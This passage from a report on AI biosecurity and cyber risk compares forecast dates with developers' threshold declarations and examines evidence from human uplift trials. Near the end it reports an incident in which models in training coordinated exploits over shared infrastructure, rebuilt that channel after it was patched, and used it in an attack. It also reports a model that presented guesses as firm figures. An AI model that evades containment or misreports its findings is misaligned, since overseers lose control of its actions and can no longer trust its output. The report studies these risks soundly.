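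The models also make conditional forecasts. Each one predicts the top score on Epoch's index of AI capabilities six months ahead, then predicts various risks on the assumption that the score is higher or lower than expected. Assuming a score at the 75th percentile of their predictions raised their forecast of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2030 by a factor of 1.42. A catastrophe here means the death of at least a tenth of humanity, so this factor can't be applied to the much smaller epidemics in the surveys. Still, the index makes it easier to see that a condition can be a sign of general progress, because few readers would think that a test score itself causes deaths.

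In July 2026, an AI model matched superforecasters on the institute's forecasting benchmark. This is good evidence of skill on questions with known answers, but nobody can yet check a model's forecasts of rare epidemics in the same way.

The dashboard can't replace a new survey of the experts. It counts an epidemic that causes 100,000 deaths or $220 billion in damage, while Parry and colleagues set the damage at $1 trillion and the 2025 survey counted only deaths. A higher figure on the dashboard could therefore reflect an easier threshold. The institute would have to ask the 2025 experts the original questions again to find out whether o3's result and the laboratory trial have changed their minds. It would also have to ask separately what each result had taught them about AI progress, the test and the difficulty of laboratory work.

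## Forecast dates and declared crossings

Some forecasters have tried to predict when AI will gain dangerous abilities, and a few give different dates for experts and novices. A developer's announcement that a model has reached the threshold may not show whether a forecast was right. In biology, developers have made most of these announcements as a precaution, while they were still unsure.

### Separate dates for experts and novices

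In the second half of 2025, after the release of GPT-5, a forecaster posted median dates for four biological abilities on an online forum. The table compares them with what Anthropic and OpenAI had declared by early December 2026. Two more rows cover AI acting alone, for which the forecaster gave no date.

| Unit | Threat | Forecast | Declared by developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert with AI | Known biological | Passed months before the post | Nothing, as there is no separate threshold |
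| Novice with AI | Known biological | Late 2025 | Anthropic, May 2025; OpenAI, July 2025 |
| Expert with AI | Novel biological | Late 2026 | No crossing |
| Novice with AI | Novel biological | Early 2028 | Nothing, as there is no separate threshold |
| AI alone | Biological | None | No crossing |
| AI alone | Cyber attack | None | OpenAI, September 2026 |

For experts and known threats, the forecaster relied on o3's score on the Virology Capabilities Test and on researchers' widespread use of chatbots. OpenAI (2025) had also said that o3 and o4-mini could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. The forecaster acknowledged that test scores do not translate directly into real-world ability.

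The evidence about novices was mixed. OpenAI had said in April 2025 that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help and would probably cross the threshold soon, but a trial of Meta's Llama 3 had found no significant uplift. In Anthropic's trial of Claude Opus 4, the uplift ratio was 2.53, while the company's mark for significant risk was 5. The control group scored 25%, so the assisted group would have needed 125% to reach that mark, which was impossible unless the scale went above 100%. The forecaster concluded that AI had not quite reached the threshold but was at most a few months away.

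The forecaster had little direct evidence about experts and novel threats, so they used METR's time horizon for software tasks instead. GPT-5 succeeded half the time on tasks that take people 2 hours and 17 minutes, and this horizon was doubling about every four months. Two doublings would bring it to about eight hours by April 2026. The horizon for 80% success had usually been about a quarter as long, so 80% success on eight-hour tasks would take two more doublings, until December 2026.

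The first part of this forecast was, if anything, too slow. On that trend, the 50% horizon would have reached 16 hours in July 2026, but METR estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early Mythos Preview in May. The second part looks too optimistic. Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 80% success was about an eleventh of its horizon at 50%. If that ratio holds, the trend would not reach eight hours of reliable work until about mid-2027.

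The forecaster based the date for novices and novel threats on an analogy with an imagined virologist guiding people with undergraduate biology degrees through original research by phone, email and video call. An AI that could do this would be close to matching humans in general. The forecaster expected AI to match humans in 2028, but with so much uncertainty that naming a month meant little.

The forecaster also called the software horizon a very weak proxy for biology, and pointed out that nobody had defined "significant" support for experts, which could mean doubling their speed or halving their budget. The dates also don't account for specialised biological design tools.

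### How the dates compare with events

Anthropic and OpenAI had already made their first declarations about novices when the post appeared. If a declaration counted as a crossing, the forecast of late 2025 was already wrong when published. The forecaster knew that Anthropic had been unable to rule out a crossing with Opus 4, and reasonably took this to mean that Anthropic was unsure.

Laboratory evidence doesn't settle the date either. One of the forecaster's signs of a crossing was AI helping 10% of non-experts synthesise influenza virus. In the Active Site trial, 4 of 77 novices with AI completed the three core tasks, which is consistent with a true rate of up to about 13%. But those tasks were simplified, and novices without AI did just as well.

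Most participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 survey expected such abilities much later, between 2030 and 2040. *AI 2027*, a scenario from the AI Futures Project, described an AI offering terrorists substantial help with designing biological weapons by late 2025. It didn't specify the terrorists' skill, so its date could belong in either the expert row or the novice row.

Dated forecasts are scarcer in cybersecurity. HackerNoob.tips' *OpenAI Signals Imminent Cybersecurity High Threshold* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on 23 January 2026 that the company would "soon" reach its High threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High the following month. Altman did not mention a human working with the AI. His accuracy is weak evidence that anyone can forecast such dates, because his own company controlled the announcement he was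 predicting.

### What developers declared, and why

The next table lists the main declarations in biology and cybersecurity, along with one about AI research. A dash marks a missing detail.

| Date | Model | Declaration | Stated grounds | Status | Trial with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Stronger safeguards for known weapons | Anthropic could not clearly rule out the ability | Precaution | Yes, but the result was below Anthropic's mark |
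| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | High in biology and chemistry | OpenAI chose to treat it as High | Precaution | None published |
| June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 | CB-1 but not CB-2 | Expert probing, team exercises and automated tests | Precaution for CB-1 | Yes, but small and mostly without controls |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Critical in cybersecurity | Benchmarks and expert-led assessments | Finding | No |
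| September 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | CB-1 but not CB-2 | – | Precaution for CB-1 | – |
| October 2026 | GPT-Rosalind-6 | High in biology and chemistry | Three of four automated tests, after adjustment | Finding from proxy tests | No |
| November 2026 | None named | Anthropic's AI research threshold | Expected progress | Forecast | No |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Critical in cybersecurity; High in biology and in AI self-improvement | – | Finding | – |

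None of these declarations rested mainly on a human trial. Anthropic's trial of Opus 4 contributed to its decision only by leaving the company in doubt. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent System Card* says the company "decided to treat" the launch as High. When OpenAI released GPT-5 a month later, it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

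In biology, OpenAI later relied on tests of AI alone. GPT-Rosalind-6, a model for approved life-science organisations, has the same weights as GPT-6 Astra but refuses fewer questions, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026). It scored 78.3% on a test of hazardous biological knowledge, and Astra scored 63.3%. OpenAI then counted refusals as correct answers, to estimate how much knowledge safety training might be hiding. That raised GPT-Rosalind-6's score to 85.0%, above the 80% mark for High. The test doesn't measure whether a novice could use the knowledge.

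By November, OpenAI's language was firmer. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes the company as having "determined" that GPT-6.2 Astra and its sister model Sol "meet" the High threshold in biology. Turner's *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) describes three new biology tests, all of which examine the model without a human partner. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2 December 2026) found mixed changes from earlier models and no distinct step change in biological ability.

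Astra's Critical rating in cybersecurity is the clearest case of a company taking precautions against a capability level and later concluding that its model had reached it. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level, and it paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security controls. On 1 September, it concluded that Astra had reached that level. By then Astra had scored 100% on a public test of exploiting known flaws. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a second test from 20 newer flaws, and Astra far outperformed its predecessor on that one too.

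Astra also found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. This is strong evidence of the relevant ability. But the threshold requires success against "many" such systems "without human intervention", and OpenAI didn't report how often the experts who led these assessments stepped in.

Anthropic, by contrast, concluded that its own model, Mythos 5.2, released in November, could not conduct cyber operations "completely and autonomously" with new offensive methods. Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* quotes this finding from the system card. The two companies use different models and definitions, so their verdicts can't show which model is more dangerous.

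A company can also admit a danger without declaring a crossing. In an October filing, Anthropic told prospective investors that its most capable models "have demonstrated" abilities that could meaningfully assist people seeking such weapons, according to *Anthropic Warns AI Could Potentially Be Used to Create Weapons* (2026), by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. The quoted sentence doesn't distinguish novices from experts, and companies about to sell shares have a legal incentive to describe risks broadly.

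### Why Mythos 5 fell short of CB-2

In June 2026, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 had not reached CB-2, its threshold for novel weapons, although it thought that the model without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors" (Anthropic, 2026). These judgments are compatible because CB-2 now requires a model to replace a world-leading specialist, whereas Anthropic believed that Mythos 5 could probably speed up an expert team and materially raise its chances of success. It added that such replacement might already be possible "in a few areas".

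The evidence for a crossing included the exercise in which two teams of general biologists beat all the specialist teams. Several experts also said the model had done work they would otherwise have hired a specialist consultant to do. In a protein-prediction test with misleading data, Mythos 5 stayed accurate while other models got worse, which Anthropic took as a sign of better scientific judgement.

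Anthropic gave two main reasons to think the model had not crossed the threshold. The model recombined published ideas well but rarely produced anything reviewers considered new. It also showed poor strategic judgement, for example by carrying out plans after detecting flaws in them. Nobody had tested its designs in a laboratory, so Anthropic could not tell whether they would work.

The first reason is stronger, because a team developing a *novel* weapon would need new ideas from the model that replaces its missing specialist. Poor judgement matters less when the model works with capable scientists, who can reject a bad plan. The threshold assumes such a team, so a weakness that would stop an AI acting alone might only slow the team.

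Later evidence gives Anthropic's verdict some support. In an exercise with Mythos 5.2 on viruses that infect bacteria, specialists wrote the highest-rated report, whereas generalists had come first in June. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. But 13 of the 16 participants said they could not have finished within the 16 hours allowed without the model, which fits the claim that it speeds up trained people.

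Anthropic tightened its safeguards in June even though it had declared no crossing. It reserved Mythos 5's biological abilities for vetted users and gave the public Fable 5, a version of the same model with filters that pass advanced biology requests to an older model. It still thought a sophisticated state making a determined attempt could have a significant chance of getting the unprotected model, for instance by stealing its weights. Less powerful users may also seek help with dangerous biological work. In September, Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*. That doesn't show how much Claude had helped them or would have helped if they hadn't been blocked.

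### Why a declaration is a poor way to score a forecast

An invented example shows how far precaution can move a date. Suppose a model's ability rises by one point a month, the threshold is 50 points, and tests measure ability with a standard error of 6 points. A developer that declares a crossing once it can no longer rule one out with 95% confidence will typically do so at

50 − 1.645 × 6 ≈ 40 points,

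ten months before the true crossing. A developer that waits until it is 95% confident of a crossing will declare at about 60 points, ten months after. Tests that were twice as precise would halve both gaps, even though the models were the same.

OpenAI went from doubt to a finding on Astra in only 25 days because it could quickly run more tests. The gap has been far longer in biology. Thirteen months after its precaution with Opus 4, Anthropic still found it "difficult to say with full confidence" whether Mythos 5 passed the threshold for known weapons.

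A company under competitive pressure also has a reason to declare a crossing late, because a declaration can restrict its work. Anthropic's first safety policy committed it to pausing development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next capability level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a Critical rating brings requirements during development as well as before release. Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 did not reach CB-2, but objects that Anthropic hasn't said what higher result would have changed its verdict. Without that figure, outsiders can't tell whether a company is being cautious or is reluctant to declare a crossing.

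Rewording a threshold can also change how a forecast turns out. The forum forecaster matched the late-2026 date to Anthropic's 2025 threshold for novel weapons, which a model could cross by substantially accelerating existing work. By that standard, Anthropic's June statement about Mythos 5 comes close to being a declared crossing, about half a year before the forecast date. Under the wording Anthropic adopted in May 2026, no crossing had occurred by early December. But the same revision lowered the scale of harm required, which could lead a later model to cross the threshold sooner.

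Anthropic's AI research threshold covers acceleration that the company either observes or expects. In November, Anthropic told investors it had met this threshold based on what it expected from future models, not what it had observed from current ones. Scoring a forecast by that declaration would therefore mean comparing the forecast with another prediction.

Parry and colleagues avoided most of these problems by asking forecasters what share of novices would complete three named tasks in a particular trial. The forecasts could then be checked against the trial's result, whatever a developer announced. Forecasts about experts and novel threats could be made the same way, with a harmless research task in place of the weapon, but someone would first have to fund the trial.

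## When evidence about one unit is used for a claim about the other

Because trials with people are scarce, journalists, policy writers and developers often use a result about one unit to support a claim about another. For example, they use a model's test score to support a claim about terrorists, or a trial of novices to support a claim about biologists. Such an inference needs a premise that connects the two units, and they often leave it out.

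### A fivefold rise in pandemic risk

In July 2025, TIME ran the headline "Today's AI Could Make Pandemics 5 Times More Likely, Experts Predict". The article drew on a Forecasting Research Institute survey in which the experts' median forecast rose from 0.3% to 1.5% when they assumed that AI matched a top team of virologists. TIME said that AI had since beaten PhD-level virologists on the relevant test, and concluded that AI could now do "the very thing" that would raise the risk fivefold.

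That test measured AI alone, but the claim was about people using AI. TIME described the danger as chatbots giving accurate advice to "amateur biologists", and no amateurs took the test. The conclusion holds only if someone with such a chatbot can use its answers to complete the laboratory work and then cause an epidemic.

In TIME's defence, the experts had those steps in mind when they made their forecasts, but they were judging the steps rather than measuring them. Righetti, who co-wrote the survey, noted in his own report that capability tests don't show how much a worrying result would raise the overall risk of an attack.

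TIME also changed what the forecast was about. The experts had considered epidemics in 2028, but TIME wrote that pandemics could be five times as likely as "just a year ago". In the print version of his *In the Loop* piece, Perrigo (2025) credited the claim to "a study of top experts", omitting the word "predictions" that follows in the online version. The forecast's condition was about a top team, so beating individual virologists doesn't show that it was met. It had been met, but the evidence came from a separate comparison by the Forecasting Research Institute and SecureBio.

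The article did warn that rare events are hard to forecast and that the participants had misjudged the speed of AI progress. It also said the institute planned to survey the same experts again, which would show whether they stood by the 1.5% after learning the test result. Closing the other gap would require laboratory trials, which so far exist only for novices.

### From novices to all of dangerous biology

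The Active Site result can also mislead in the opposite direction. One biosecurity commentator worried that readers would infer a small overall risk from the small benefit to novices. That inference holds only if trained people gain no more from AI than novices do, which the trial couldn't test because it included no trained people.

The forecasters who learned the result partly adopted this reading. Their median estimate of the risk of a human-caused outbreak fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, although that risk also includes attacks by experts and laboratory accidents. A forecaster who lowered the estimate that much because of novices alone would have to believe that novices accounted for at least a third of the risk. Righetti estimates that, before AI improves, people without a biology PhD account for only about a quarter of the attacks expected from lone attackers. But the forecasters may have had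 another good reason to lower their estimate, since the trial also showed that the laboratory work was harder than they had thought.

Even a claim about novices needs more than a null result. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend an equivalence test, in which researchers decide beforehand how large an effect would matter and then check whether the data rule out an effect that large. The Active Site trial would rule out a fivefold uplift but not a doubling.

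The trial also has little bearing on trained people, such as scientists. CBS News reported that Anthropic blocked scientists in September 2026 for using Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development.

### From scientists to a wider audience

Commentators on Anthropic's disclosure then drew conclusions about less skilled people. Wain-Hobson's *Anthropic Park 2* quotes the virologist Marc Eloit, who saw no case among Anthropic's examples that was impossible without AI but said that AI puts such work "within reach of a wider audience".

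These two opinions are compatible, because AI can add little for a scientist and a lot for a beginner. But the cases support only the first. The second would need evidence that people without a scientist's training can ask the same questions and carry out the answers.

War on the Rocks' *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* (October 2026) also uses evidence about one unit to support a claim about another. It argues that AI tools already beat experts at some design tasks, in ways that let "moderately skilled people" alter existing viruses. But its main example is a well-equipped team of experts at a biotechnology company, who spent months using AI to adapt a harmless virus for gene therapy.

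According to the article, smaller teams might follow because a larger share of AI-designed proteins now work. This does reduce testing. If one design in a hundred works, a team has to test about 300 to have a 95% chance of finding a good one, but if one in ten works, it has to test only 29. The team still has to know how to make and test those 29, however. Researchers could measure how much skill this takes by giving the same tools to people with different amounts of training and testing their designs for a harmless protein in a laboratory.

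### Anthropic's CB-2 decision for Mythos 5.1

On 1 September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos 5.1 did not cross CB-2, its threshold for a model that lets a well-resourced team do without a world-leading specialist. The evidence came from several units and was mixed.

| Evidence | Unit | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RNA prediction and design | AI alone | Better than at least three quarters of 57 skilled people |
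| Probing by biology experts | Experts with AI | Median uplift rating of 2 out of 4 |
| Probing by chemistry experts | Experts with AI | Two compared the model to a knowledgeable specialist; a third rated it 0 |
| Defensive exercise in plant biology | Five teams with AI | Teams with specialists did slightly better than teams without |
| Weapons-planning exercise | Anthropic's science fellows with AI | Marginally feasible plans with significant gaps |

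The model passed Anthropic's mark for notable ability when it worked alone, but no expert rated its help as equal to a world-leading specialist's. Anthropic called the automated tests "necessary but not sufficient" and gave more weight to the exercises with people, which is the right priority for a threshold about a human-AI team.

As with Mythos 5, Anthropic's main reasons were a lack of new ideas and poor strategic judgement. It added that Mythos 5.1 misreported some published findings and presented guesses as firm figures. Users who knew how to challenge the model caught more of these errors, while others kept them in their work. The same faults would therefore harm a novice's project more than an expert's. The team that CB-2 describes falls in between, because it has trained scientists but lacks the specialist.

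Outside reviewers of the decision agreed that the model probably did not cross the threshold, but objected that the judgement relied too heavily on a few people's opinions. Fewer than ten experts may have taken part, and only three rated the model's help with chemistry, so one chemist's rating of 0 matters a great deal. The reviewers asked Anthropic to recruit more experts, develop new automated tests for CB-2 and let outsiders assess the evidence. Outside testers had examined the model's autonomy before release, but Anthropic reported no equivalent assessment for chemical and biological risk.

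More ratings would make the average more reliable, but they wouldn't show whether the model can replace a specialist. Researchers would have to test that by giving the same harmless problem to three sets of teams: some with neither a specialist nor the model, some with a specialist, and some with the model. If the teams with the model matched those with a specialist, and both beat the rest, the model would have replaced the specialist on that problem. If all three sets did equally well, the problem was too easy to require a specialist.

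Anthropic's plant-biology exercise ran about half of this experiment, comparing teams with and without specialists but giving every team the model. The graders could not reliably tell which plans came from specialists, and the best team without a specialist beat a specialist team on every measure. Seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model. These results suggest that the model narrowed the gap between specialists and non-specialists, but measuring by how much would require a comparison with unaided teams.

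The reviewers also suspected that the RNA test understated what the model could do alone. They estimated that the human participants had 2 to 10 times the model's resources. At the reviewers' own prices, the ratio is higher, at 6 to 15 times, because two to three hours of a researcher's time at $150 to $250 an hour costs $300 to $750, while the model had a $50 allowance of text.

Anthropic's results give this suspicion some support. In a second version of the test, the model had twice the text allowance, 24 hours instead of two, and eight earlier attempts to learn from. It improved on every measure. Nobody can tell how much of the gain came from the extra text and time rather than the earlier attempts.

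Anthropic already conceded part of the reviewers' case in the system card. It wrote that even experienced researchers struggle to get the best scientific help from a model. It also suspected that the version its experts tested, which lacked the usual safety training, had worse weaknesses than the released model, and said this modestly reduced its confidence. It kept the same stricter biology safeguards it used for Mythos 5.

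Mowshowitz argues in *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* that, as models pass the formal tests, decisions about CB-2 now rest on "largely vibe checks". He trusts Anthropic to make them responsibly but doesn't think regulation can depend on such trust. Recruiting more experts would address his concern only if Anthropic also said in advance which ratings would count as crossing the threshold.

### Laws and policy reports

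California's SB 53 uses "catastrophic risk" both for help with weapons and for cyberattacks by AI alone. Readers need to know which clause applies to tell whether evidence that a model poses a catastrophic risk concerns a human-AI team or AI alone.

Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab, which has £100 million of government money, is meant partly to make sure that AI doesn't help "anyone" build a biological weapon, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* (November 2026). "Anyone" includes both novices and experts, so the lab will need separate tests for each group to find out whether it has succeeded.

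*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, treats the units separately. It compares dangerous projects to ladders. A novice, an expert, a company and a state start with different rungs in place, so the same model takes each a different distance. The UK's AI Security Institute found that non-experts with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory plan. CSIS treats this as evidence about writing plans, not about carrying them out.

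In a study from August 2026, researchers used AI to design viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of the nearly 300 they tested worked. The work needed experts, specially trained models and extensive laboratory screening. CSIS therefore doubts that a novice or an AI agent could soon do something similar with a dangerous virus, but thinks AI may strengthen a laboratory that already has these resources.

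It recommends that the US government test what novices, experts, organisations and states can do with and without a model. These tests would measure the uplift for each group, but they would not show how much of the model's ability each group had left unused, because the recommendation does not include a test of the AI acting alone.

### Which inferences hold

The last column of this table uses the invented success rates from the start of the report: 18% for a novice with AI, 72% for an expert with AI and 60% for the model alone.

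| Evidence about | Claim about | Holds when | Usual error | Estimate and true rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | Novice with AI | The novice can hand over the whole task and use the result unchanged | Too high if the novice must ask good questions or judge the answers; too low if the AI failed only because it had no hands | 60%, 18% |
| AI alone | Expert with AI | The expert adds nothing and accepts the AI's work | Too low for success; too high for uplift if the expert could already do the task | 60%, 72% |
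| Novice with AI | Expert with AI | Training makes no difference to the task | Too low for success; often too high for the uplift ratio | 18%, 72% |
| Expert with AI | Novice with AI | AI supplies every skill that the novice lacks | Too high for success; often too low for the uplift ratio | 72%, 18% |
| Any team | AI alone | People only pass on commands and results | Too high if people added skill; too low if they got in the way | 72% or 18%, 60% |

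The error can be large. In Zhang and colleagues' biology questions, novices with AI scored between about 0.5 and 1.3 times as much as the models alone. If a model scored 50% on similar questions, novices using it could score anywhere from about 25% to 65%. In the trial of medical advice, the ratio for naming a relevant condition was below 0.4, so a model score of 50% would correspond to less than 20% for people using the model.

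Some results carry over from one skill level to another. If experts with AI can do at least as well as novices with AI, experts can also complete a task that novices complete, and novices will probably fail at a task that experts fail at. The reverse doesn't follow, so novices' failures in the Active Site trial don't show that experts would fail, and Anthropic's September cases, which involved scientists, don't show what a beginner could do.

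Uplift results for novices do not carry over to experts, or the reverse. In the reverse-engineering trial, novices worked faster with AI while experts showed no significant change, so results from either group alone would have been misleading about the other.

### Safeguards for the wrong unit

A developer that misidentifies the unit may choose safeguards that don't address the danger. Refusals, identity checks, user monitoring and account bans can stop a person who wants to misuse a model. Containment limits what an AI system can reach, and alignment work tries to make the system behave as its developers intend. Both matter most when the system acts alone.

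The Hugging Face incident, which involved no malicious user, was a failure of containment. According to a timeline cited by CSIS, models in training had used shared infrastructure to coordinate exploits weeks earlier. OpenAI fixed the immediate flaws and resumed training, but within days the agents had rebuilt the channel they used to coordinate, and they later used it in the attack. Better containment could have cut off that channel, but it does little to stop a person who reads a chatbot's advice and acts on it elsewhere.

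A model can also become safer in one respect and more dangerous in the other. According to Mowshowitz's summary of Anthropic's results, Mythos 5.1 is more willing than Mythos 5 to cooperate with misuse, but better at respecting explicit limits. In multi-turn conversations about biological weapons, the share of safe responses through Anthropic's API fell from 94% for Fable 5 to 73% for Fable 5.1. Averaging these results into a single safety score could hide the need for stronger protection against misuse.

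An agent is also not necessarily safe just because nobody has asked it to do harm. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* (October 2026) warns that an agent with a broad research goal and weak oversight might take dangerous steps its supervisors never requested. The article acknowledges there is no public evidence of an agent starting a biological weapons project by itself.

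A few safeguards work against both human-AI teams and AI acting alone. A company that makes synthetic DNA can refuse a dangerous order whether a person or an AI agent placed it. According to CSIS, the US government's update to its screening framework was due in August 2025 but was still unfinished a year later. The research organisation RAND recommends such screening as part of a layered defence, along with restricted access, detection of misuse, and deterrence. Deterrence is the least likely of these to work on AI acting alone, because it depends on the attacker fearing punishment.

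### The case for proxy tests

Developers have a practical reason to test AI alone even when a threshold concerns people using AI. Vaccaro and colleagues want far more human trials, but they accept that models change from week to week while a large trial takes months. Repeating a full trial at every stage could stall evaluation and leave policymakers regulating old models. The reviewers of the Mythos 5.1 decision also expect expert exercises to become impractical as models improve faster.

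Vaccaro and colleagues propose predicting uplift from benchmark scores with a formula of the form

U ~ β₁BM₁ + β₂BM₂ + … + βₙBMₙ

Each BM is the model's score on one benchmark, and each β is how much uplift changed with that score in earlier human trials. Developers would then need to run new trials only as spot checks or when the formula predicted uplift above a set level.

Suppose novices had an uplift ratio of 1.5 with a model that scored 40% on a benchmark, and 2 with a model that scored 50%. A straight line through these invented results predicts a ratio of 2.5 for a model that scores 60%, but a line fits any two points perfectly, so the fit isn't evidence that the prediction is reliable. Experts would also need a separate line. A May 2026 review found 11 controlled trials of biological uplift, but they used different tasks and people of different skill, so they are too few to estimate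 such a relationship reliably. The relationship may also no longer hold once physical skill, which the benchmark doesn't measure, becomes the main obstacle.

Until better data exist, proxy tests are most useful when they are more likely to overstate risk than understate it. A test of AI alone usually overestimates what novices can achieve with a model's advice. If the model gets the answers wrong, novices who depend on it will probably fail too, so a developer can reasonably postpone a novice trial if the score is low. A high score would justify temporary safeguards while the developer runs the trial.

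The same test is much less reliable for showing that a model can't help experts, because experts can correct the model and finish what it could not. For example, before leaving out human trials for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic could have repeated the model's failed protein-design campaign a few times with a biologist guiding the model.
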